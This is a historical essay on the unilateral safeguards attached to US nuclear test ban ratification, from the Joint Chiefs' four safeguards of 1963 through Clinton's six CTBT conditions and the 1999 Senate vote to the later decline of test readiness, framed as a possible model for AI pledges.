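# Safeguards attached to arms control ratification, and what they would look like for AI pledges

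## The 1963 test ban and the Joint Chiefs' four safeguards

When a state gives something up under an arms control treaty, its officials worry that the other side will cheat, withdraw or get ahead. Since 1963 the United States has dealt with this worry partly through safeguards, which are measures a state takes on its own, within a treaty's terms, to offset the risks of joining it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, made the first four safeguards the condition of their support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty. A state that signed a pledge on how it will build, test or use AI would have much the same worry, and the test-ban safeguards offer more than sixty years of experience with one way of handling it.

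### What the treaty banned, and why it left out underground tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground if the fallout stays inside the testing country. It does not limit how many weapons a state may build or keep. President Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, described it as prohibiting "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police."

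That phrase more or less explains the gap. The three governments had spent five years trying to agree a ban on all tests, but had got stuck on inspection. A rival can sample the debris from an open-air test from a distance, but an underground test leaves mainly a tremor, as a small earthquake does. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the dispute through declassified US documents. In the summer of 1958 Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified a visit. American underground tests later that year seemed to show that telling a test from an earthquake was harder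 than the scientists had thought. The new estimate was wrong, because Air Force analysts had overcounted small Soviet earthquakes, but secrecy hid the mistake for several years, and in the meantime the estimate made more inspections seem necessary.

After that, the two sides argued mainly about how many inspection visits to allow each year. The United States began by asking for 20 and came to treat 8 to 10 as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union usually offered three. It refused visits altogether in late 1961, but a year later Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hinted at two or three again. The gap had shrunk to a few visits a year, but the two sides still couldn't close it. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have found out how weak his country was. When negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963, they tried again for a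 full ban, failed again to agree on underground tests, and settled for a ban in the three environments that each side could watch from outside.

This compromise shaped what the Chiefs asked for afterwards, because a treaty that permitted underground tests let the United States keep developing weapons while complying.

The treaty then needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so if all hundred senators voted, 34 could defeat it. In March 1963 Senator Frank Church, who wanted a test ban, told a student audience that the Senate probably would not ratify one that year (*Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*, The Harvard Crimson). The Chiefs were a large part of the difficulty. In April, four months before the signing, they argued that the United States could keep its superiority in nuclear weapons only by testing energetically "in all environments." Burr and Montford judge that the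 Chiefs would have doomed a treaty if they had testified against it. Kennedy therefore had to win them over.

### The Chiefs' statement of 12 August 1963

A week after the signing the Chiefs wrote down their terms in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They said that they had set aside all their former positions and looked only at this treaty at this moment. They began with four criteria for an acceptable limited ban:

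1. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to reach, a significant lead in any militarily important area of nuclear technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
2. Successful cheating must not seriously harm the balance of military power. The Chiefs took for granted that Moscow would use any reasonably safe chance to test in secret.
3. The United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay, either on reasonable evidence of a violation or because its national interests were in peril.
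4. If the treaty fell short on Soviet leads or on cheating, it must bring adequate advantages somewhere else.

The Chiefs judged that the Soviet Union was ahead in high-yield weapons (very large bombs), both in the technology and in knowledge of the explosions' effects. The two sides were about even at intermediate yields, and the Soviets lagged somewhat at lower yields. The Chiefs thought the Soviets were further along in defence against ballistic missiles, though the American system did not depend on atmospheric tests. They thought the United States was probably ahead in small battlefield weapons, although the Soviets might have run very small tests without Washington's knowledge. When they counted stockpiles, delivery systems and production plant as well as technology, the Chiefs considered the United States clearly ahead in its ability to fight a strategic nuclear war.

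The Chiefs concluded that if both sides obeyed the treaty, the United States could not overtake the Soviet lead in big bombs, while the Soviets could probably catch up in small ones by testing underground. On its face, this failed the criterion on Soviet leads. The Chiefs resolved the problem by deciding that the biggest bombs were not militarily important. The declassified copy of their statement has a blank where the size should be, but Senator Stuart Symington quoted the public version in the Congressional Record (1963) for 24 September, and the missing words are "100-megaton range." Symington added that, according to the Secretary of Defense, the United States could develop a warhead of 50 to 60 megatons for its B-52 bombers without further testing. The Chiefs' judgment was still a little convenient, because the Air Force had been asking for a very large bomb since the 1950s, as its chief,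 General Curtis LeMay, testified.

The Chiefs were fairly calm about Soviet cheating. They thought secret tests could teach the Soviets something about missiles, missile defence and anti-submarine warfare, and about high-yield weapons if the tests took place in outer space. But tests in space were expensive and difficult, and tests in the air or under water ran a fairly high risk of detection, depending on their size. The Chiefs judged that any progress the Soviets made in secret would be "a relatively minor factor" in the overall balance, "if adequate safeguards are maintained." They did not say how much cheating would matter if the United States let its own programme run down.

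The United States' right to withdraw on 90 days' notice satisfied the Joint Chiefs, but they worried that the Soviets might abandon the treaty abruptly and launch a full series of atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union had ended an informal halt to testing that way in September 1961, after long preparations, as Senator J. William Fulbright recalled in the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963).

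The Chiefs acknowledged that the treaty had military disadvantages, which safeguards could reduce. To outweigh those that remained, they cited two possible political gains. The treaty might widen the split between the Soviet Union and China, and it might slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other states. They wrote that these possibilities were important enough to offset the foreseeable technological losses. So even in the document that first proposed the safeguards, the case for the treaty also rested on diplomatic gains, which the Chiefs presented as conditional, with an "if."

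The Joint Chiefs' most serious reservation was the fear that "a euphoria in the West" would erode vigilance and the willingness of the United States and its allies to keep paying for their defence. This fear was about how democracies behave and had little to do with yields or detection. Even if both sides followed the treaty exactly, the West could end up weaker if voters and legislators felt safer than they were and stopped funding what had made the treaty tolerable.

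### The four safeguards

The Chiefs lettered their safeguards (a) to (d), and later writers turned these into Safeguards A to D.

Under Safeguard A, the Chiefs wanted underground test programmes that were "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing," to add to knowledge and improve weapons in every area of military significance. The risk was that without such tests American weapons would stop improving while the Soviets caught up by testing underground. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 study *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes how much could be learned from underground tests as a key uncertainty in 1963, and reports that the tests soon proved very valuable. It quotes a Pentagon official who in 1971 credited them with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles effective against defended targets.

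Under Safeguard B, the Chiefs asked for modern laboratory facilities, and for programmes in theoretical and exploratory work that would "attract, retain and insure the continued application" of scientific talent. These measures guarded against the loss of staff, because weapons design depended on a small number of specialists who could take their skills elsewhere if the work became dull or seemed likely to end.

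Under Safeguard C, the United States would keep the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric testing promptly if national security required it or the Soviets abrogated the treaty. This was meant to guard against surprise, since a state planning to break out could choose the date and prepare for it, leaving its rival to start from whatever it had kept ready.

Safeguard D was better monitoring, to detect violations and to maintain American knowledge of Soviet and Chinese nuclear work generally. It addressed the risk of undetected cheating, but its scope went well beyond the treaty because it covered China, which had refused to sign. It was the only one of the four safeguards that the Chiefs qualified, asking for improvement "within feasible and practical limits."

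The four safeguards depend on one another. Detecting a violation is of limited use to a state that cannot respond to it. A quick return to atmospheric testing needs trained people, and regular underground tests keep those people in practice. The list contains no figures. The Chiefs did not say how many weeks or months "promptly" meant, how many tests a year would count as aggressive, or how small an explosion the monitors should be able to detect. As a result, later officials could claim to honour a safeguard at very different levels of effort.

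Safeguard D is unilateral monitoring, which relies on a state's own sensors, intelligence and analysts and needs nobody's permission. People confuse safeguards of this kind, and Safeguard D especially, with treaty verification. Verification, in the sense the Geneva negotiators fought over, requires the parties' agreement and cooperation, as with control posts on Soviet soil or visits to the site of a tremor. The 1963 treaty did not provide for inspections, so the United States had to rely on unilateral monitoring to check Soviet compliance.

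The treaty's withdrawal clause lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Safeguard C provides the practical means of using that legal right. The Chiefs were content with the clause but still asked for the safeguard, because permission to test is of little use to a country with no test site, instruments or crews standing by.

The third source of confusion is only a shared word. The International Atomic Energy Agency also uses "safeguards," for the inspections and accounting by which it checks that states are not diverting civil nuclear material into weapons. A test-ban safeguard, by contrast, is a promise a state makes to itself. No foreign inspector checks whether it is kept, so only Americans could hold the United States to the Chiefs' list.

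### From the Chiefs' list to the president's letter

The administration was willing to accept the safeguards. In his message of 8 August, four days before the Chiefs finished their statement, Kennedy had already told the Senate that underground testing would continue, that the laboratories would stay active, that the country would be ready to resume atmospheric tests, and that it could deploy further means of detection. The White House either knew in advance what the Chiefs would ask for or shared their view. Kennedy's officials repeated these points to Senate committees through August.

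Many senators still wanted more. On 9 September, as the debate opened, the Senate's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee released a report in which six of its seven members warned of "serious, and perhaps formidable, military and technical disadvantages," as Time's *The Congress* reported that month. The subcommittee's chairman, John Stennis, and the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, Richard Russell, both opposed the treaty.

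Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, described what happened next in a Senate speech on 11 September (Congressional Record, 1963). He had some 40,000 letters in his office and petitions against the treaty with 10,000 names. In every hearing he attended, he had noticed the same anxiety about whether the country was ready to resume testing and what it would do if the Soviets broke the treaty. He drafted a resolution for both houses of Congress to calm these fears, then dropped it because he had come to think that assurances should come from the president. On Monday 9 September, he and Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, spent 45 minutes with Kennedy. Dirksen insisted above all that the United States must be free to resume atmospheric testing "forthwith" if the Soviets cheated. Kennedy's letter reached Dirksen by hand at 6:30 the next evening, and he read it aloud on the Senate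 floor the day after.

President Kennedy gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963). Four matched the Chiefs' safeguards. The other four dealt with the use of nuclear weapons in war, Soviet forces in Cuba, the status of East Germany and nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes.

Kennedy's letter did not match the Chiefs' safeguards exactly. On underground testing he promised equipment, facilities, personnel and funds, which is more concrete than the Chiefs' wording, but only until a more comprehensive treaty became possible. On the laboratories he promised a vigorous programme of weapons development but left out the Chiefs' language about attracting and keeping scientists. The readiness pledge was stronger because it included Dirksen's word "forthwith". The treaty's withdrawal clause requires three months'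 notice, so the letter in effect claimed that a Soviet violation would free the United States at once. The monitoring pledge was narrower. Kennedy promised to expand the detection of violations "as required" but did not mention wider intelligence on Soviet and Chinese weapons. Perhaps these differences should not be given too much weight, because Kennedy presented the letter as a restatement of what his officials had already said, and Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, took it the same way.

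The letter added the president's signature to a public promise to the leaders of both parties, which made the safeguards a political commitment but not law. The assurances were not in the resolution of ratification, the text by which the Senate consents to a treaty and to which it can attach binding conditions. Senator Joseph Biden pointed out in 1999, about a later president's list, that such statements cannot bind future presidents. Kennedy also gave his word "in confidence" that Congress, which controlled the money, would support these policies.

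The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

It is hard to say how much of that margin was due to the safeguards. The Congressional Research Service calls Kennedy's assurances instrumental in winning Dirksen, and through him the Senate. The dates complicate that account. *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963), a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper Press, describes Dirksen announcing his support on 9 September, after Kennedy had agreed to send a letter but before he had sent it. Dirksen said the letter would be "extremely helpful" in calming other senators. As early as 29 July, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*, officials were predicting 80 to 83 votes in favour and a hard core of about 20 against, almost exactly the final result.

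Officials have reasons to sound confident, and such a forecast makes sense only if they expected the Chiefs not to testify against the treaty. The August bargain with the Chiefs therefore probably affected the outcome more than the September letter, which gave nervous senators something to cite when they explained their votes at home.

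## Three views of what safeguards achieve

The Joint Chiefs accepted the 1963 test ban treaty on condition that it came with the safeguards. General Thomas Power, who headed the Strategic Air Command, the force of nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, still opposed it, partly because he doubted that the country would keep up the effort the safeguards required. Anyone who saw a test ban as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons could object that the safeguards supported the arms effort the ban was supposed to restrain.

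These three views came up again in the 1990s debate over the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the United States signed in 1996 and the Senate voted on in 1999. The stakes were higher than in 1963 because the treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests on which the 1963 bargain had depended.

### The six conditions of 1995 to 1999

The old Safeguard A called for aggressive underground testing, so it could not survive a treaty that banned such tests. The United States had in any case not tested since September 1992, under a voluntary moratorium. Clinton (1995), in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and that he would enter it only with a new set of safeguards. In the White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997), the six conditions are, in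 outline:

- A: run a programme of stockpile stewardship, which maintains warheads through experiments, simulation, inspection and refurbishment instead of explosive tests, and so keep high confidence in their safety and reliability.
- B: keep modern laboratories and research programmes that attract and retain scientists.
- C: keep "the basic capability" to resume banned tests if the treaty ceases to bind the United States.
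- D: continue research and development to improve treaty monitoring.
- E: keep developing intelligence on nuclear arsenals and weapons programmes worldwide.
- F: be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the secretaries of defense and energy can no longer certify high confidence in a weapon type that they consider critical to deterrence.

Safeguard B had hardly changed since 1963. D and E split the old monitoring safeguard in two, and C no longer contained the word "promptly". Safeguard F was new, and it connected the safeguards in a way the Chiefs' version had not. If stewardship failed, the secretaries would say so, the president would use the treaty's withdrawal clause, and the capability kept under C would let the country test again. Clinton also admitted that existing monitors would not reliably detect very small tests. In Safeguard D he promised to work on that gap, without claiming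 to have closed it.

Such promises have varied in legal form as well as content. Kennedy made his in a letter. Clinton made his in a presidential statement and repeated them when he sent the treaty to the Senate. The Senate went further in 1990, when it approved two treaties with the Soviet Union that capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons. It wrote safeguards into the resolution of ratification, but only as a declaration that they should weigh in budget decisions. The Congressional Research Service records that this was to be "consistent with national interests and resources", which left later governments wide discretion.

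In October 1999, Democrats tried to close the gap by making the six safeguards conditions of the Senate's consent, "binding upon the President". Biden (1999) proposed this in *Amendment to the CTBT on the Advice and Consent of the Senate* on behalf of his party's leader, Tom Daschle. He argued that the conditions, unlike a letter or a statement, would constrain every future president. The largest change was to Safeguard F. Clinton had said that a president "would be prepared" to withdraw from the treaty. Under the amendment, the two secretaries would have to certify the stockpile every year, giving their reasons and any dissenting opinions in writing. A president who determined that testing was necessary "shall" consult the Senate and withdraw.

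The amendment's text is weaker than that. The duty to withdraw begins only once the president has decided that tests are necessary. The secretaries only recommend, and a laboratory director's doubts would reach the president as advice. The amendment could not guarantee funding either. Biden said that it would assure money for stewardship, which then cost about $4.5 billion a year, although he acknowledged that the House of Representatives had been reluctant to pay. The House votes on budgets but not on treaties, so a condition in a Senate resolution could not bind it. The condition did add a penalty, however. Biden said that if Congress stopped paying, the president could treat the condition as unmet and leave the treaty.

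### Safeguards as the thing that makes a treaty acceptable

General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 6 October 1999 that his bottom line was that "the Joint Chiefs support ratification of the CTBT with the safeguards package." He had been more exact in February 1998, when he told a House committee that the package "establishes the conditions under which the United States would adhere to the Treaty", according to the State Department's International Information Programs. The Chiefs were therefore endorsing a treaty and a set of domestic programmes together, much as their predecessors had in 1963.

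Shelton thought that the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and make advanced designs harder to develop, and that the safeguards would preserve a strong deterrent. Ellis (1999), in *Defense Secretary Cohen Urges Congress to Send Signal on Nonproliferation*, reports that Shelton based his support on current intelligence estimates and the Energy Department's projections for stewardship. Shelton added that the stewardship programme "must be given the money, management, and support necessary". His judgment therefore depended partly on budgets that had not yet passed.

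Other officials set the same condition. When Senator Olympia Snowe asked the defense secretary, William Cohen, whether he would support the treaty without stewardship, he said no, according to the Congressional Record (1999) for 12 October. At a hearing, Senator Carl Levin pressed the directors of the three weapons laboratories until each accepted stewardship as a substitute for explosive tests. John Browne of Los Alamos said yes if the government provided "sustained resources" and Safeguard F was in place. Bruce Tarter of Livermore also relied on Safeguard F, and said he could testify only to what stewardship could do, because the treaty was for the senators to decide. The Congressional Record (1999) for 8 October contains these exchanges and a joint statement in which the three directors expressed confidence in a "fully supported and sustained" programme. Without the safeguards, the administration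 would have lost the support of at least its defense secretary, and probably of the laboratories.

Cohen argued that the country should rely on its scientists, even though stewardship might fail, and use its right to leave the treaty if it did. He thought leaving would do some harm to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but no more than rejecting the treaty immediately. If he was right, ratifying with the option to leave is at least as good as refusing to ratify, and may be much better.

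The Congressional Research Service set out the fullest version of this view in June 2009, two months after President Obama promised to seek ratification again. It described two ways for senators to settle a treaty's fate. They can debate its merits, which seldom changes votes, or bargain over measures to reduce its risks, which often does. Suppose supporters have 66 of the 67 votes they need. The 67th senator can then demand a great deal, but the treaty passes only if the other 66 accept the demands.

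Some safeguards have nearly universal support, such as a steady supply of young weapons scientists. The treaty's supporters dislike others but would accept them to win votes. Beyond some point, the package becomes so demanding that they would rather have no treaty. A deal is possible if the 67th senator would accept a package that stops short of that point. The study argues that undecided senators may have good reasons to bargain. Some may want political cover. Others may think that the United States will never test again anyway, so ratifying gives up very little, while their votes could secure lasting improvements in American defences.

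That last reason is perhaps the best argument for this view. By 1999 the country had gone seven years without testing, and it had no binding safeguards. For a senator who expected the moratorium to continue, the choice was whether it would come with safeguards.

### Safeguards as promises that fade

According to Time's *Defense*, Power appeared at a closed session of Senator Stennis's subcommittee in August 1963, without warning to the Pentagon's civilian leaders, and said that the treaty was "not in the best interests of the U.S." Stennis told reporters afterwards that Power doubted whether the country "can or would maintain" its nuclear superiority under the treaty. The wording is Stennis's, but it usefully separates ability from willingness. The safeguards addressed ability with laboratories, test sites and sensors, but they could not really address willingness, since a list of safeguards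 is itself only a statement of what the country would do.

Opponents in 1999 raised both parts of this doubt. Six former defense secretaries, including James Schlesinger, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, wrote that confidence in the stockpile "would inevitably decline" without tests. Senator Jon Kyl read their letter into the Congressional Record (1999) for 8 October. Kyl supported stewardship as a research programme but did not think it could replace testing. Senator John Warner added that the programme would need at least five or six more years, and possibly twenty, to put all its tools in place. If these critics were right about the science, the safeguards would fail however well they were funded. Their claim is about whether safeguards can work, so a record of generous budgets would not refute it.

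Cohen and Biden relied on the right to withdraw, but the opponents did not believe that a president would use it in time. Senator Bob Smith accepted that the United States could leave if it lost confidence in its weapons, but asked whether it would by then be "too late to catch up". Warner asked what would happen to the countries that had followed the American lead and given up testing. Foster (1999), in *Statement of John S. Foster, Jr. Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, asked, "What level of concern will justify an abrogation?" Foster, a former weapons designer, pointed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Washington was still debating although the other party, the Soviet Union, no longer existed. The United States did leave that treaty in 2002, so it can evidently withdraw from an arms control agreement, but Foster's point was about how long it hesitates.

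Spring (2001) extended this argument in *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. He wrote that the Senate was right to find Clinton's safeguards inadequate, because the United States had rarely withdrawn from arms control treaties. He also expected the treaty to distort the advice that was supposed to trigger a withdrawal. If officials already thought that ending a voluntary moratorium would do too much diplomatic damage, they would expect breaking a ratified treaty to do even more, and would be tempted to "fudge" bad news about the warheads. Cohen had compared leaving the treaty with never joining it, whereas Spring compared leaving it with ending the moratorium. Both comparisons may be sound, in which case joining is worthwhile but leaving is harder than Cohen suggested.

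Biden answered the charge of fudging by saying that a failing stockpile could stay hidden only if the laboratory directors lied to the secretaries, and the secretaries and the president went along with it. That addresses deliberate deceit, but Foster had described how designers could make honest mistakes. Designers who must choose between an expensive repair and a cheap one will come under pressure to be "reasonable", and without tests they cannot check whether their confidence is justified. Foster recalled that during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, designers felt they were making great progress with calculations and laboratory experiments. Once testing resumed, he said, "we found out how badly we had fooled ourselves." Safeguard F depends on somebody noticing a problem, so an honest mistake could keep it from working.

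By 2009 the opponents could also argue from experience. According to the Congressional Research Service, they held that the United States had not properly carried out its existing safeguards and would do no better with new ones. Three senators who had voted against the treaty, including Kyl, wrote to President Bush in 2008 about the "decline" of the nuclear deterrent. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said in April 2009 that only actual tests or a new generation of warheads could keep the stockpile safe, which ruled out a treaty that depended on maintaining old designs.

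### Safeguards as payment for the arms effort

Advocates of disarmament object first to what the safeguards require. Under the 1963 list, the United States had to keep improving its weapons, so a treaty that many people hoped would slow the arms race came with a public commitment to continue it through underground testing. Clinton's milder list was about keeping existing weapons safe and reliable, but it still committed the country to maintaining laboratories on which "continued progress in nuclear technology depends".

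The Congressional Research Service presents this objection as one that advocates of disarmament "might (or might not)" hold, and names nobody who had made it. The objection rests on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, in which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. Many non-nuclear states regard a complete test ban as a central part of what the nuclear powers owe them, and the promise of one helped persuade them to extend the 1970 treaty indefinitely in 1995. If the United States ratified a test ban while spending heavily on its weapons, these states might decide that it was not serious about disarmament. They might then be less willing to put pressure on Iran and North Korea, accept stricter inspections, or ratify the test ban themselves. The test ban cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified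 it, and nine of them had not done so by June 2009. A package of safeguards that persuaded the 67th senator could therefore discourage some foreign governments whose ratification the test ban also needs.

Spring, writing as an opponent, paraphrases a stronger version of this view. He wrote that foreign and American officials who favoured US disarmament thought essential parts of stewardship went against the treaty's spirit, and that they would call the same work a violation once the United States had ratified. The treaty's preamble gives that argument some support, because it describes an end to testing as an effective measure of nuclear disarmament. Spring quoted the preamble because he expected such complaints to deprive stewardship of support, leaving the country with neither tests nor a working substitute.

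The two groups of critics contradict each other on whether safeguards last. One expects the money and attention to run out, while the other, which objects on disarmament grounds, assumes they will continue. Both groups can be right only about different programmes or different times, for example if laboratory budgets grew while test sites decayed.

The disarmament objection also depends on evidence that the safeguards caused the spending. The Congressional Research Service expected the United States to maintain its nuclear forces whether or not it ratified, and Obama promised to do so in the same speech in which he promised to seek ratification. If the government would have spent the money anyway, the safeguards did very little harm to disarmament. They did considerable harm if bargaining for votes added weapons or factories that Congress would otherwise have refused. The 2009 study discussed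 extending the safeguards to warhead factories and to missile, bomber and submarine forces, which none of the earlier lists had covered. According to the study, any package the treaty's supporters were comfortable with would probably be too weak to convince its opponents.

### The Senate accepts the safeguards and rejects the treaty

The 1999 vote was a limited test of the idea of a bargain, held under poor conditions. Clinton had been asking the Senate for a vote for two years, and Smith recalled that Democrats had threatened to hold up other legislation until they got one. The Republican leadership then offered a fourteen-hour debate with one amendment for each side, and every senator agreed. Clinton (1999) urged senators to add safeguards to the ratification measure "as they normally do", but the normal procedure takes time. Biden pointed out that senators had settled 28 conditions for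 the Chemical Weapons Convention before the floor debate began. The Foreign Relations Committee held its hearing on the test ban only on 7 October, a day before the floor debate opened.

It soon became clear that the treaty would fail, and senators on both sides looked for a way to postpone the vote. But they had scheduled it by unanimous consent, and several senators refused to release the others from the agreement (Congressional Research Service, 2001).

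The Democrats had to use their single amendment to add the six safeguards, because the text before the Senate contained only the treaty. Biden suspected that the Republicans had left the safeguards out because they would have strengthened the case for the treaty. But on 12 October Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and led the opposition, said, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." The Senate adopted them by unanimous consent. It then rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51, with one senator voting "present", 19 votes short of the 67 normally needed. Every Democrat but one voted for the treaty, and all but four Republicans voted against it.

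Opponents could accept the conditions without giving anything up. The conditions called for good laboratories and good intelligence, which most senators already wanted, and would take effect only if the treaty passed, which opponents meant to prevent. Agreement on safeguards therefore does not imply agreement on the treaty they accompany. The vote is weaker evidence about whether safeguards can win votes, because doubtful senators were offered very little in exchange for their support. The amendment put the president's 1995 offer into a firmer legal form but added no new programme, and the timetable left senators no time to ask for one.

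The Senate approved the 1963 treaty by a wide margin and the two 1990 treaties by 98 to 0, all with safeguards. Under those treaties the United States kept the right to test underground, and Safeguard A meant real explosions. In 1999 it meant a programme that was still building some of its main instruments. Safeguards probably reassured people most when they relied on something the country already knew how to do.

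The Senate had tied the six binding conditions to the treaty, so they failed when it voted the treaty down. The moratorium on testing continued. Cohen had told senators that he opposed a unilateral halt to testing unless it was linked to a treaty, but the vote left the country with a unilateral halt and no treaty.

### Metrics, testimony and a monitoring office

General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs who reviewed the treaty for Clinton, gave the fullest answer to critics who expected safeguards to fade. In January 2001, after the treaty's defeat, he proposed that the administration and the Senate jointly reassess its value ten years after ratification and every ten years after that. If grave doubts remained, the president would be prepared to withdraw. Spring replied that a review could not remove political pressure that came from inside the Senate and the administration.

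In 2009 the Congressional Research Service considered how safeguards could have a more continuous effect. It blamed much of the dispute over whether safeguards fade on the vague wording of every version since 1963, which let each side pick its own evidence. Supporters pointed out that Congress had appropriated $68.9 billion for stewardship between 1996 and 2008, slightly more on average than the administration had requested. Opponents could quote a congressional commission on nuclear strategy, which had just called recent funding for the safeguards "inadequate". The study therefore suggested adding specific measures to each safeguard, either in a presidential letter or statement or in the resolution of ratification.

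Annual testimony to Congress was the simplest of these. The heads of the laboratories, the warhead factories, the Nevada Test Site and the monitoring agencies would report on progress and problems, in most cases alongside people "holding other perspectives". The other witnesses matter because officials whose budgets depend on Congress have reasons both to exaggerate trouble and to hide it. Some measures would exercise skills directly. Barry Hannah, who had overseen a Navy warhead programme, proposed a yearly rehearsal of a nuclear test with a dummy device, and the physicist Richard Garwin proposed a warhead design competition every five years. Others dealt with withdrawal. A president who wanted to leave the treaty would have to ask Congress at the same time to authorise particular tests, to show that the need was immediate. That would reassure people who feared a casual withdrawal, but it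 would also let Congress block a necessary one.

For metrics, meaning measurable indicators of performance, the study had as many doubts as hopes. A target such as the capacity to build 100 warheads a year is easy to check, but nobody can set it sensibly before deciding how many weapons the country needs. Research has no end point, and its pace is hard to predict. The study considered using a level budget, adjusted for inflation, as the yardstick, and found four problems:

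- Requirements change, and a figure that changes with them may be no yardstick at all.
- A fixed sum cannot respond to new scientific opportunities or to problems that scientists have solved.
- If one warhead develops an expensive fault, the repair takes money from everything else.
- A budget measures what goes into a programme, and a safeguard is supposed to guarantee what comes out.

The study also said that a congressional committee would probably lack the staff, expertise or patience to follow dozens of commitments across several agencies. It suggested a permanent monitoring office, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, or in an outside scientific body such as the National Academy of Sciences. The office could at least make fading visible, and someone would have to explain it each year. But it could not compel Congress to fund the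 programmes it monitored, and it would need its own annual appropriation, so it could fade in the same way.

Careful drafting can therefore make a safeguard easier to check, but it can't settle whether states keep such promises. The three views disagree on four questions of fact, and the decades since 1963 provide evidence on each. Power's doubt depends largely on whether test readiness lasts when nobody expects to use it, and on whether weapons experts stay competent without test explosions. Any claim that safeguards make a treaty safe also depends on whether monitoring reveals cheating early enough for a useful response. The objection from disarmament depends on whether safeguards do more damage than they prevent.

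## Whether the ability to resume testing lasted

Safeguard C, the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests, is a good place to check General Power's doubt because readiness can be measured by restart time. Restart time is how long a state needs to resume an activity it has given up, counted from the decision to resume. In 1963 the Chiefs had recent reason to care about restart time.

### The restart of 1961 and 1962

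The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Americans then dismantled most of their test organisation in Nevada and the Pacific, according to William Ogle's history of the return to testing. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built nuclear weapons, was spending $8.6 million a year to keep the idle proving ground at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll. It planned to cut this to about $5 million by July 1960 and reduce the contractors' staff from 450 to 300, and expected no significant loss of readiness. In January 1960 the Defense Department went further and advised that it could no longer justify maintaining the ability to resume tests there within twelve months. Yet the military had a growing list of questions that it could answer well only by setting off large explosions in the air or under water.

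The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with a series that included 14 explosions of more than a megaton. Ogle's history puts the largest at 63 megatons, though later estimates are nearer 50. It describes the programme as showing every sign of careful preparation.

The United States responded with a small underground test in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet restart. President Kennedy approved atmospheric tests on 10 October, according to Air Force Magazine (2012), but the first one did not take place until 25 April 1962, over the Pacific, six and a half months after his approval and nearly eight months after the Soviet restart.

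The 1962 series was a success once it began. Air Force Magazine calls it the largest in American history and says planners organised it in record time. The Defense Nuclear Agency's official account lists 29 bombs dropped from aircraft and five high-altitude explosions at Johnston Island. According to Ogle's history, the people who rebuilt the test organisation found the work "technically agonizing" and very expensive. It also mentions major political obstacles to atmospheric testing. Safeguard C could shorten only the technical part of a restart, so better-kept test sites would not have saved all of the eight months.

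### What the money bought after 1963

According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense's Nuclear Agency, 1947-1997* (2002), Safeguard C became a standing programme, the National Nuclear Test Readiness Program. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission ran it together. The Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970), a secret document that has since been released, describes how they divided the work under an agreement of September 1965. The Pentagon provided ships, aircraft, delivery missiles and weather data, while the Commission provided the nuclear devices, the equipment to arm and fire them, and protection for the public outside the test area. Much of the programme closed in 1970.

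The main base was Johnston Atoll, about 800 miles from Hawaii. It had rocket launch pads, buildings for storing and assembling rockets, and stations to receive their data. In Hawaii the programme used airfields and warehouses, and a site on Kauai for rockets that would sample the debris of an explosion. NC-135 jets carried recording instruments, and RB-57 aircraft collected samples from the air. One committee studied only the waves that an explosion might raise at sea. In June 1965 Joint Task Force 8, the staff that prepared overseas tests, had 159 posts, not counting the contractors who built and maintained the bases.

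By 1965 the two agencies could drop test bombs from aircraft, and launch some missiles, within two months of an order. They held joint exercises to stay that ready. Two months was less than a third of the time between Kennedy's approval and the first atmospheric test of 1962, so for a few years the safeguard roughly met the Chiefs' request. But only the opening tests could begin that soon. The programme's plan of October 1968 listed tests that would begin anywhere from two to 24 months after an order. It also shifted the emphasis from bombs dropped by aircraft to high-altitude explosions, which would show how missile-defence warheads performed.

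### The decline from 1969

In October 1969, six years after the treaty entered into force, the Pentagon and the Commission agreed to spend less and accept a slower restart. They took these steps:

- The Air Force took over Johnston Atoll. Most test facilities there went on stand-by, and crews removed the rocket launchers and put them in storage.
- The agencies stopped maintaining the stock of sampling rockets on Kauai, although the launch site stayed open.
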